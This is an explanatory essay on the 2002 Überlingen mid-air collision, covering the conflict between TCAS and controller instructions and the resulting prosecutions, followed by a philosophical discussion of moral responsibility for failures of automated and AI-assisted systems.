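The collision happened over Germany, but Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, handled that airspace from Zurich. Two controllers came on duty at 17:50. At about 21:15 one of them went to a lounge to rest, and his colleague didn't expect him back until the morning. No written rule allowed this, but controllers had done it for years and managers knew. The night shift once had three controllers, so two could work while the third took a break. When Skyguide ran short of staff, it cut the shift to two, but the long break continued.

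The remaining controller did the radar and planning work for all of Zurich's airspace and took on some of the supervisor's duties, for which nobody had trained him. An assistant helped with routine coordination but wasn't qualified to control traffic. The BFU's appendices, which begin with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, reprint Skyguide's written conditions for working alone in the daytime. These conditions required working radar and communication systems, a visual conflict alert, and a supervisor who checked the traffic frequently. The lone controller had none of these safeguards in full that night.

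Technicians had arrived at about 21:10 to change the layout of the upper sectors, a job of about six hours. They switched the workstations to a fallback radar mode, which still showed aircraft but no longer matched them to their flight plans automatically. The visual conflict alert also stopped working. The controller knew that fallback mode raised the minimum separation from 5 to 7 nautical miles, but he didn't know he had lost the alert. Neither controller had read the notices about the work. According to the BFU, reading them would have made little difference because they didn't explain how the work would affect the equipment.

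The technicians also wanted to switch off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller refused at first, then agreed when the departing system manager assured him that a backup was available. The backup was faulty. A second system manager and a technical expert were present during the work, but nobody had told the controller why they were there.

A delayed Airbus then approached nearby Friedrichshafen. The controller had to guide it on a different radio frequency at the next workstation, so he rolled his chair between two screens set to different scales. He tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen on the faulty backup phone system.

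The Boeing had climbed to 36,000 feet with the controller's permission, arriving at 21:29:50. Twenty-one seconds later the Tupolev's crew called and reported the same altitude. The aircraft were still about 64 nautical miles apart but on crossing paths, and he didn't notice the conflict. In Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, a conflict alert went off at 21:33:24, and controllers there tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They didn't broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency because the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first, and they couldn't reach him. The BFU agreed with their decision, since a warning from another centre would have caused confusion and very probably wouldn't have prevented the collision.

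To keep the aircraft properly separated, the Zurich controller had to act by 21:33:49. He noticed the conflict a minute too late.

### The last fifty seconds

| Time | Control room | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS gives the same warning; the co-pilot has just left his seat for the lavatory |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | The instructor, who is in command, orders a descent before the message ends | |
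| 21:34:56 | Message ends | TCAS says to climb just as the aircraft starts down | TCAS says to descend, and the captain complies within about two seconds |
| 21:35:00 | An audible conflict alert sounds and nobody hears it | | |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction, then says the other aircraft is to the right | Crew acknowledge and keep descending; the Boeing is to their left | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS says to descend faster, and the captain complies |
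| 21:35:19 | Controller is dealing with the Airbus | | Crew report a "TCAS descent"; the controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS says to climb faster | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision | Collision |

The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction. A co-pilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS command was "climb". The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot flying pulled back on the control column for a few seconds, then pushed it forward again after the controller repeated his instruction. At 21:35:24 the co-pilot repeated that the TCAS command was to climb.

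TCAS and the controller had chosen different aircraft to descend, each for an ordinary reason. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, and TCAS normally sends the lower aircraft down so that the two paths don't cross. The controller chose the Tupolev because its flight strip already showed a later descent to 35,000 feet. If the Tupolev had instead been 50 feet lower than the Boeing, TCAS would presumably have told its crew to descend, as the controller did.

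Either instruction could have prevented the collision by itself. The BFU thought the controller's instruction, though late, would have worked if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so a Boeing that stayed at 36,000 feet would have passed well above it. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the TCAS instructions would also have worked if both crews had followed them accurately. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Both safeguards had responded to the conflict, whereas reliability analysts usually worry that two safeguards will miss the same one.

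The version of TCAS on board could reverse its instructions only if the aircraft had swapped places vertically and were more than 100 feet apart. Its designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust it less. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

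### What each had to go on

| | Information available | Information missing | Rule followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Both aircraft at 36,000 feet; the Tupolev starting down | What TCAS had told either crew | Separate aircraft as if they had no TCAS, until a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre |
| Tupolev crew | Both instructions; the Boeing's position on a small display | That TCAS had told the Boeing to descend | The flight manual's statement that air traffic control is the main protection against collisions |
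| Boeing crew | The TCAS instruction; perhaps some of the radio messages to the Tupolev | That the Tupolev's crew were not following TCAS | The airline's manual: follow TCAS at once and never manoeuvre against it |
| TCAS units | Height, distance and closing speed | The controller's instruction and the pilots' intentions | Send the aircraft in opposite directions, assuming that each crew responds within five seconds |

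The controller's information was also out of date. His display refreshed every 12 seconds, and the last update before 21:35:24 showed the Boeing only 100 feet below its assigned altitude, which was within normal tolerance. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. He could otherwise learn of the TCAS instructions only from a pilot's report. The Boeing's report was delayed, first because the captain was flying by hand while his co-pilot got back to his seat, and then because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. The Boeing's crew reported as soon as the frequency was free, 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, but the Airbus was calling on the other frequency at the same moment.

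### Which instruction had priority

The Tupolev's flight manual was inconsistent about whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS. It described keeping a visual lookout and carrying out controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS instruction, yet its table of procedures called the response to "climb, climb" a recommendation. The manufacturer's guide for pilots, on which both airlines based their procedures, was also inconsistent. It called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but told pilots not to delay or modify their response to it.

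The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, hadn't settled the matter. It warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction, but in an attachment to a volume of mainly technical specifications. In its operating procedures for pilots, it said that TCAS was there to assist them and that nothing should prevent captains from using their best judgement. European regulators had advised more clearly in 1998 that a pilot who received conflicting instructions should follow TCAS. But this advice had no legal force for either aircraft, because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, belonged to the group that issued it.

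The crews' training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, under a programme based on clear American guidance. The Tupolev's pilots had received 40 hours of theory and 8 hours of practice on the ground, without a simulator. Their airline said they had never received a real TCAS instruction.

The BFU argued that the only sensible rule is to follow TCAS immediately and then tell the controller. TCAS gives an instruction only when other means of separating aircraft have failed or are no longer enough, and by then there may be too little time to consult anyone. The pilot also has no better basis for deciding, especially at night, when another aircraft's lights give little idea of its height or path. Most importantly, the two aircraft's TCAS units coordinate their instructions, so a crew that does the opposite of its instruction endangers the other aircraft,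 whose pilots are doing as they were trained.

This is a strong argument for a rule that every crew follows, but a weaker one if only some crews follow it. The Boeing's pilots obeyed their instruction to descend, as the BFU recommends, and collided with the Tupolev. They couldn't tell from the instruction whether the other crew's manual gave such instructions the same priority as their own did.

### The near-collision over Japan

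The same conflict had almost caused a much larger disaster 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan was handling about a dozen aircraft under supervision when he noticed that two Japan Airlines flights were converging, a Boeing 747 climbing out of Tokyo and a DC-10 in cruise. He meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but said the 747's flight number, and the 747's captain began to descend. The 747's TCAS then issued a command to climb, and the DC-10's issued a command to descend. The 747's captain kept descending because he judged this safer than reversing the manoeuvre, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS. The supervisor tried to correct the mistake but called a flight number that belonged to neither aircraft.

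The 747's captain saw the DC-10 in time and dived beneath it. He could avoid it because it was afternoon and he could see where it was going. The two aircraft, carrying 677 people, passed about 135 metres apart, and the dive injured 100 of the 427 people on the 747. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision but couldn't judge its altitude from them.

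The Japanese investigators recommended that ICAO make clear that TCAS takes priority over a controller. They published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. Japan had already raised the issue with ICAO, but the international procedures had not changed. Earlier publication might not have prevented the collision, because the guidance would still have had to be added to the manuals and training of an airline in Bashkortostan. European and American regulators had reached much the same conclusion by 2001, but it had not been added there.

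### Changes to the rules and to TCAS

ICAO adopted the present rule in November 2003. It gives TCAS precedence over the controller and forbids pilots to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to a TCAS advisory.

Changing the software took much longer, even though engineers had developed a modification to the reversal logic before the collision. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the modified TCAS reversed its instructions, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed their new instruction. A later form of this modification went into TCAS version 7.1, which can detect that two aircraft are descending together and reverse its instructions even when the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart. The European Union required version 7.1 on new aircraft from 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

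The 2003 rule largely settles the conflict Franssen identified between the operator's roles as a reliable component and as an independent judge, but only for the half minute or so of a TCAS manoeuvre, when the pilot is mainly a component. This is reasonable when the pilot has no better information than the machine, but it makes the designers responsible for foreseeing what happens when another crew doesn't comply. TCAS version 7.1 deals with one such case.

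Neither change ensures that the controller knows what instructions the pilots have received from TCAS. TCAS equipment can send its instructions to the ground automatically, but the link was not in use in 2002 and some centres still don't display the information. A controller who doesn't know about a TCAS instruction can still contradict it, but pilots now have a clear rule about which instruction to follow.

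### Prosecutions, damages and a killing

The Zurich controller, Peter Nielsen, never faced a court. On 24 February 2004 Vitaly Kaloyev, a Russian architect whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev, went to Nielsen's home near Zurich and stabbed him to death. Kaloyev said he had gone there for an apology. A Swiss court sentenced him to eight years in prison, which an appeal court reduced to five years and three months. He was free by the end of 2007. Investigators had interviewed Nielsen four times, and the BFU wrote that he cooperated readily and answered every question. Its report, which drew on those interviews, came out about three months after his death.

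Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. Swiss prosecutors charged eight of its employees with negligent homicide. In September 2007 the district court in Bülach convicted four of them and acquitted the others. Three managers received 12-month suspended prison sentences, and the fourth person convicted received a fine.

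The Tupolev's operator, Bashkirian Airlines, sued Germany. Skyguide controlled the German airspace around Überlingen under agreements between the Swiss and German air traffic control providers. In July 2006 a court in Konstanz held that this was not a valid way to hand over a state function, and that Germany was therefore liable for Skyguide's mistakes. No German official had been controlling either aircraft, so this was liability without personal fault. Germany appealed, and the parties settled in 2013 before a higher court ruled. In Spain, relatives of the victims sued companies that made and supplied TCAS, and the Spanish Supreme Court upheld an award against them in 2015.

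In the Japanese case, prosecutors charged the trainee and his supervisor with professional negligence resulting in injury. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2006, but the High Court convicted them in 2008, sentencing the trainee to 12 months in prison and the supervisor to 18 months, both suspended. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in October 2010, with one of its five judges dissenting. The majority held that the captain's failure to follow the TCAS advisory did not break the chain of causation, because the mistaken instruction had strongly influenced him. It also found that the controllers knew enough about TCAS that they could have foreseen it would issue a descent advisory to the DC-10.

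Foreseeing it would have been harder than this suggests. The controllers would have had to predict what instruction a crew would get from a device they couldn't monitor, within seconds of giving an instruction they didn't realise was wrong. But they had an alert showing that the aircraft were converging, and the trainee named the wrong flight, so the majority's view had some basis.

The Swiss authorities could not try Nielsen after his death, and nobody can know whether they would have charged him had he lived. The cases therefore don't support the conclusion that Swiss courts punish managers and Japanese courts punish operators.

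### Three descriptions of Überlingen

The states involved in the investigation disagreed over what to emphasise, each mainly faulting people from other countries, and the BFU printed their objections in its appendices. Russia, where the Tupolev came from, stressed the controller's errors and argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, since they could hear his instructions to the Tupolev. Switzerland wanted the Tupolev's descent below its assigned 35,000 feet listed as a cause. Bahrain stressed the failings of Skyguide's management and complained that the conclusions left out poor teamwork in the Tupolev's cockpit.

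Some of these claims can be checked against the timeline. The Tupolev collided 110 feet below its assigned altitude of 35,000 feet, which it had passed about three and a half seconds earlier, judging by its rate of descent. If it had levelled off there, it might have narrowly missed the Boeing. The Boeing's co-pilot was away from his headset for the first messages, and the captain was carrying out a TCAS manoeuvre. They might have worked out what the Tupolev was doing, but their rules gave them no reason to stop following TCAS.

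Operator error is the most familiar description of the collision. Nielsen missed a conflict that was visible on his display for minutes, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against TCAS. The BFU lists both as immediate causes. But calling them errors doesn't explain why experienced people made them. The BFU found no reason to doubt Nielsen's general competence, and considered the Tupolev's crew well qualified. Nielsen had been involved in another loss of separation in May 2001, but he was also working alone that time, with nobody to catch his mistake. Describing the collision as operator error makes Nielsen and the Tupolev's pilots answerable for it, but they had all died before the BFU published its report.

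Faulty interaction between components better explains the last 36 seconds, from the first TCAS instructions to the collision. It explains how two instructions, either of which would have been enough to prevent a collision, together produced one, and why a height difference of 50 feet mattered so much. It doesn't explain why the controller noticed the conflict so late. People are still answerable under this explanation, because some wrote the inconsistent manuals and left ICAO's rules unclear, and others decided when to introduce the modified software. The Spanish case covered some of them, but no court convicted anyone at ICAO or in the Russian authorities for the guidance.

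Nielsen was alone, without a visual alert or a working telephone, because of organisational failure. Skyguide had a safety policy, but the people planning the maintenance didn't involve the safety department, so its risk manager couldn't assess the work. With a second controller at the desk or the visual alert switched on, somebody would very likely have separated the aircraft before TCAS had to intervene. The BFU estimated that the alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. On this description, Skyguide's managers are answerable, as the Swiss court found.

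The Japanese case shows that the organisation's staffing was only partly to blame. Two people were at that desk and they had a conflict alert, yet the controller's instruction and TCAS still contradicted each other. Better staffing in Zurich would probably have saved the people over Überlingen, but until the rules changed, a late instruction from any controller could have created the same contradiction.

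The organisational and interaction descriptions therefore explain different parts of the accident, and both are needed. The operator-error description adds the particular acts that connected those parts, but explains the least by itself. The descriptions also differ in how long the people they hold answerable had to act. Nielsen had minutes to notice the conflict, and the Tupolev's instructor had seconds to choose between two instructions. Skyguide's managers had known for years that one controller worked alone at night, and regulators had been publishing inconsistent guidance on TCAS since the 1990s.

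## Can a person be responsible for what a system does?

A Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees over the Überlingen collision, although none of them was controlling either aircraft. Some philosophers doubt that every such accident has a responsible person to find. Their reasoning fits in five lines:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she controlled it and knew what she was doing.
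2. A person who works as a component of a system has limited control over what the system does, and limited knowledge of it.
3. So operators are often not responsible for harm that the system causes.
4. Nobody else controls the whole system either.
5. So often nobody is responsible.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and lines 3 and 5 are supposed to follow from them. "Responsible" here means morally responsible, so even if the argument is sound, an operator may still have to explain herself to an authority, and a company may still have to pay.

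### How much control, and how much knowledge

In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) divides the usual conditions for responsibility into a causal criterion and a volitional one. A person meets the causal criterion if the outcome would not have happened without something she did or failed to do. She meets the volitional criterion if she didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. The causal criterion is a threshold, but people can be more or less ignorant and more or less free, so responsibility comes in degrees.

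Thompson accepts these criteria but rejects many of the excuses that officials base on them. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive who rewards crews for finishing fast can't foresee which crew will skip which check, but she should know that some crew probably will, and Thompson thinks that is enough. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they didn't choose their options. In Aristotle's example, a sea captain caught in a storm isn't to blame for the storm, but he still chooses whether to throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship.

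Another common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Suppose two supervisors each authorise technicians to switch off an alert, and either authorisation would have been enough. If one supervisor had refused, the alert would still have been switched off, so neither seems to have caused it. But if this excuses one supervisor, it excuses both, and then nobody caused it. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other sufficient act.

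The first premise is true only when corrected. To be responsible, a person must have been able to act differently in a way that mattered, and she must have known of the danger or been at fault for not knowing. She doesn't need to control the whole outcome, just as a driver can be responsible for running a red light without controlling the traffic.

### What a component can still do

The second premise is usually true of operators. A traffic manager may see a recommended route without knowing why the software chose it, and a controller can't inspect the radar that feeds her display. But limits on control and knowledge only reduce responsibility, and line 3 follows only where those limits are severe.

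Thompson judges junior officials' excuses by comparing the officials with their peers, asking what an average official could have accomplished in the circumstances, according to a review of his collected essays, *Restoring Responsibility*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the invented case of the skipped software test, the controller has a full excuse because an average controller could not have known that the display was wrong. A controller who switches off an alert because the noise annoys her has no excuse, because an average controller could have left it on.

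This test has to be based on what people could do rather than what they normally do. Otherwise, it would excuse everyone in a unit where everyone silences the alert.

### Many hands

The third premise (line 4) is an old worry about government. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation collectively. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility. The person at the top may have been unable to prevent the harm, and blaming the organisation collectively makes no distinction between the clerk who objected and the manager who overruled him.

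One case in his 2017 chapter is the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. BP's managers had approved riskier pipes than the company's own standards called for. Halliburton's cementing procedure had known flaws. Transocean, which operated the rig, skipped a certification that might have exposed the problems, and the workers didn't know who was in charge when the rig exploded. The government agency that was supposed to regulate drilling also had the job of promoting it.

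Nobody controlled all of this, so the case fits the premise. But particular people made each of these decisions, and several had the authority and knowledge to decide otherwise. Thompson thinks investigators could go much further than they usually do in identifying such people. He concedes, though, that even then the harm will often exceed the sum of the individuals' faults.

That mismatch is weaker evidence of missing responsibility than it seems, because it can arise when only one person is involved. If a hiker leaves a campfire smouldering and it burns down a forest, her moderate carelessness has had terrible consequences, but few people would say that part of the responsibility is missing.

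The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that are both called "many hands". In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, some of them are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. Responsibility for the oil spill looks fragmented, with one person responsible for the pipes and another for the missing certification. Line 5 requires responsibility voids, but "nobody controls the whole" establishes only that responsibility is likely to be fragmented.

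Responsibility voids can still happen. Suppose an airspace office redraws a route, a staffing office moves a controller to another shift, and a software team changes how often a display refreshes. Each change is safe by itself and follows the rules, but together they overload a sector. Anyone whose job was to check the changes against each other is the obvious candidate for responsibility. If nobody had that job, one can ask who should have created it, but the answer may be a long-retired official who had no reason to think of it.

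Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to watch for defects in an organisation's structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail to act. He calls this prospective design responsibility. He admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved. The overseers must be independent of the organisation and know it well. These requirements conflict because people learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it.

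### Machines that learn

In Thompson's cases, people make decisions that other people could in principle have checked. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines remove even that possibility.

He starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and this description passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. For a candle, common knowledge takes the place of a manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. For some accidents, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. One example is a vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole while a technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive.

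Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If it still falls into a hole, the operator can deny having steered it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained after landing. Matthias thinks both are right, and he expects such cases to become common on Earth. He imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting.

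Matthias's history of programming describes designers losing control in stages. A designer who writes a program line by line can find and fix any error. In a system built from explicit rules, she may not know the order in which the computer applies them, but she can still read them. She can't read what a neural network has learned, because it is spread over many numerical weights, so she can only test the network from outside. If the machine keeps learning in use by trial and error, her test results go out of date, and she has to let it make mistakes because that is how it improves. An operator can't always supervise it either, because it may have better information than he does or work too fast for him. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine's actions to take responsibility for them, and he thinks giving up these machines is unrealistic.

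Matthias's argument depends on how specific a person's foresight has to be. The lift's manufacturer can predict that a lift learning by trial and error will sometimes leave people waiting, but not that it will strand a particular executive on a particular morning. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it guarantees nothing about a particular case. By Thompson's standard, knowing that mistakes of that kind were probable is enough for responsibility. Thompson's standard seems better here, because the manufacturer could have added a fixed rule that no one waits longer than five minutes, whatever the lift has learned, without foreseeing the executive's case.

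Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the danger. Another of his examples is a program that checks patients for lung cancer where there is no pathologist. Its designers deliberately made false alarms more likely than missed cancers. They couldn't know which healthy patients would get a frightening diagnosis, but they chose a design that meant some would. That may have been the right choice, and they can be asked to defend it.

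So a responsibility gap does exist where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm, but it is narrower than Matthias suggests. It also depends on the technology. Hawk, one of the two software agents that took NATS's trainee exam, follows rules that its developers wrote, so they can look up why it gave an instruction. An agent that had learned from years of radar recordings would be much closer to Matthias's examples.

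### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a system fails, people tend to blame the operator closest to the accident, even if she had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Her oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Yet within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline saying human error was mainly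 to blame, and the presidential commission later wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor one.

Thirty years later, an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall, and kept it up. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

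Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Under the American guidance she cites, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. No certificate covers how well the pilot and the autopilot work together. If an accident results from that interaction, only the pilot can officially have failed. American regulations also make the captain "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and have kept that wording as computers have taken over more of the flying.

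Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's own system was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. She was writing before the case ended. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

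Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator could see some of what was happening. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, did not produce one. It gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that these accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and that the technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong.

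Elish's evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and the coverage of them, mostly in America. It shows that this kind of blame occurs, but not how often. The operators she discusses were also partly at fault. She accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, and police said Vasquez had been streaming a television programme. People treated these operators as though they had nearly all of the responsibility, when they had only part of it. That mistake is subtler than blaming an innocent person, and probably more common.

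Researchers have started to test this tendency directly. In experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people assigned a person more responsibility for a bad outcome when that person's partner was an AI than when it was another human. Elish would predict this, though one might have expected people to blame the machine.

Other results conflict on whether people blame machines less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reviews one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. The result seems to depend a good deal on what people are comparing. The paper's new study compares how mock jurors divide the fault for an accident involving an AI system when the AI can be assigned a share and when it can't.

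The difference can decide a case. Suppose jurors would assign 40 percent of the fault to the software, 25 percent to the company and 35 percent to the injured person. If the law won't let them assign any to the software, and they keep the other shares in proportion, the company's share rises to about 42 percent and the injured person's to about 58. In many American states, someone who bears more than half the fault for her own injury recovers nothing. (These figures are invented, and real jurors may move the software's share somewhere else.)

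### Opposite failures

A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone are opposite failures. There is a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. In a moral crumple zone, people blame someone who meets those conditions only partly or not at all.

A responsibility gap and a crumple zone can each hide the other. After an accident for which nobody is responsible, the public may still want a culprit, and the operator is the easiest person to find. A company can also create a crumple zone by trying to close a gap. If critics complain that nobody answers for its software, the company can require an employee to approve every output. Each decision then has a name on it, but the employee may have no more control than before. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that this is happening with AI products, whose providers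 disclaim downstream harm while a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors. The reverse happens when an inquiry rightly excuses the operator but stops there, so that the people who designed her job also escape responsibility.

### Four gaps

The five-line argument is about blame, and blame isn't the only thing that can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish these gaps:

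| Gap | What goes missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame | A crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | A doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's AI |
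| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who consider only the technical benefits |

Closing one gap may leave the others open. When members of Congress asked the FAA who would be accountable if SMART went wrong, they were asking about public accountability. The FAA could answer fully by naming an office that must explain the tool's failures, but nobody might deserve blame for a particular failure. A traffic manager who accepted a bad route might deserve blame but be unable to explain why the software had proposed it.

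Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think bureaucracies were already producing gaps in culpability before learning machines, and that AI adds opacity and involves more people. They worry that people who can legitimately escape blame have less reason to be careful, and that victims are less likely to receive compensation. They favour designing systems for meaningful human control, which would address the four gaps together.

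### Somebody knew

Designers and managers usually know that a system can fail, and the most direct reply to line 5 is that they are responsible for the decision to run it anyway. Thompson gives the example of the agencies that rated American mortgage securities before the financial crisis of 2007. Some analysts there knew that securities with top ratings were worth almost nothing. Investment banks pressed hard for high ratings and the work was lucrative, but the agencies could have lowered the ratings, as they eventually did.

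The reply works less well when the people who know about a defect cannot fix it and those who could fix it do not know about it. Thompson observes that this can happen, but adds that those who could have fixed it usually should have known. That is often true, since managers can ask about defects and avoid punishing the people who report them. But it has to be shown case by case, and hindsight makes ignored warnings look clearer than they did at the time, among many others.

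### Duties that come with a job

Another reply is that people accept duties when they accept a role. Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury, in *Introduction*, define a role as a collection of responsibilities, each owed to someone with the authority to assign it. They think it is a mistake for engineers to define a role only by what its holder can do on the computer. In their example, a hospital's software doesn't let a ward sister reserve an empty bed for a patient she is expecting, so she doesn't record the bed as empty. She breaks her duty to report beds accurately in order to keep another duty.

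Dobson and colleagues also separate the duty to make something happen from the duty to answer for whether it happened. A manager who delegates the first duty stays responsible for that decision, and he normally can't delegate the second. A government minister, for example, answers for mistakes in her department that she didn't know about.

Role duties explain how someone can be answerable for what she didn't control, but being answerable is closer to accountability than to blame. An employer could write "responsible for all outcomes" into a job description, but signing it would give the employee no more control. If role duties alone justified blame, any organisation could create a crumple zone by contract. A role justifies blame only to the extent that it also gives the employee the time, information and authority to do the job. When it doesn't, she still has a duty to say so if she can.

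### Blaming the organisation

If responsibility is hard to divide among individuals, one could assign it to the organisation. Philosophers have argued at length about whether a company can be a moral agent. Thompson thinks the answer matters less than they suppose, because a court can fine a company and the public can condemn it either way. An organisation can also pay compensation and make reforms on a scale that no employee could.

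He objects to holding only the organisation responsible. A fine ultimately falls on people, and often not on those who made the mistake. A public air traffic service would have to pay it with money from airlines or taxpayers. And if nobody inside the organisation faces consequences, the people who make the next decision have little reason to make it differently.

In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) go further and argue that one can't assign responsibility to separate actors at all. People and machines act jointly, and responsibility arises from the relations between them. Their example is a boy with a hand-washing compulsion who tries a wristband that detects stress. His therapists depend on his parents, on technicians and on sensor data they only partly understand.

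This is a convincing account of why no one person can guarantee the boy's treatment. But if the wristband gives too many alerts, somebody in the network has to change the setting. Thompson makes a similar complaint about the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which avoided blaming individuals and wrote sentences such as "Information was not shared". A reader who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know who didn't share it. Kropp and Renner do keep a separate idea of accountability, for whoever must answer for the consequences, and their approach needs it.

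### Is there a new gap at all?

Some philosophers accept that nobody may be culpable and deny that this is a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller require AI to reduce the total risk and to keep the risk to each person as low as is technically feasible. If it does both, they hold, the remaining accidents are nobody's fault and wrong nobody.

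Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they say this reply comes close to begging the question. Engineers know what counts as reasonable care in building a bridge. The dispute is about whether anyone can set a comparable standard for a system that behaves unpredictably and whose behaviour depends on its maker, programmers and users.

The objection is fair, but it only partly supports line 5. If nobody set a standard, someone still decided to put the system into use without one, and that person can be asked why. The argument holds only for accidents in which people took the precautions they could and had no reason to expect that kind of harm. In other accidents, somebody is usually responsible for something, even if for much less than the whole disaster.

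### Two hundred recommendations

An invented case shows how the conditions work together. During an eight-hour shift, software sends a traffic manager 200 recommendations. He spends 20 seconds on each and accepts them all. One recommendation reroutes a dozen flights away from a storm and into a sector where a controller has just gone home sick. Her overloaded colleague notices a conflict late and orders a steep descent, during which a flight attendant breaks her leg. The software had been using that morning's staffing list, and the manager's screen didn't show staffing.

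His employer ran tests before introducing the software, but he never saw the results. In the tests, about 1 recommendation in 100 had a serious fault, and managers working at this pace caught 1 fault in 10.

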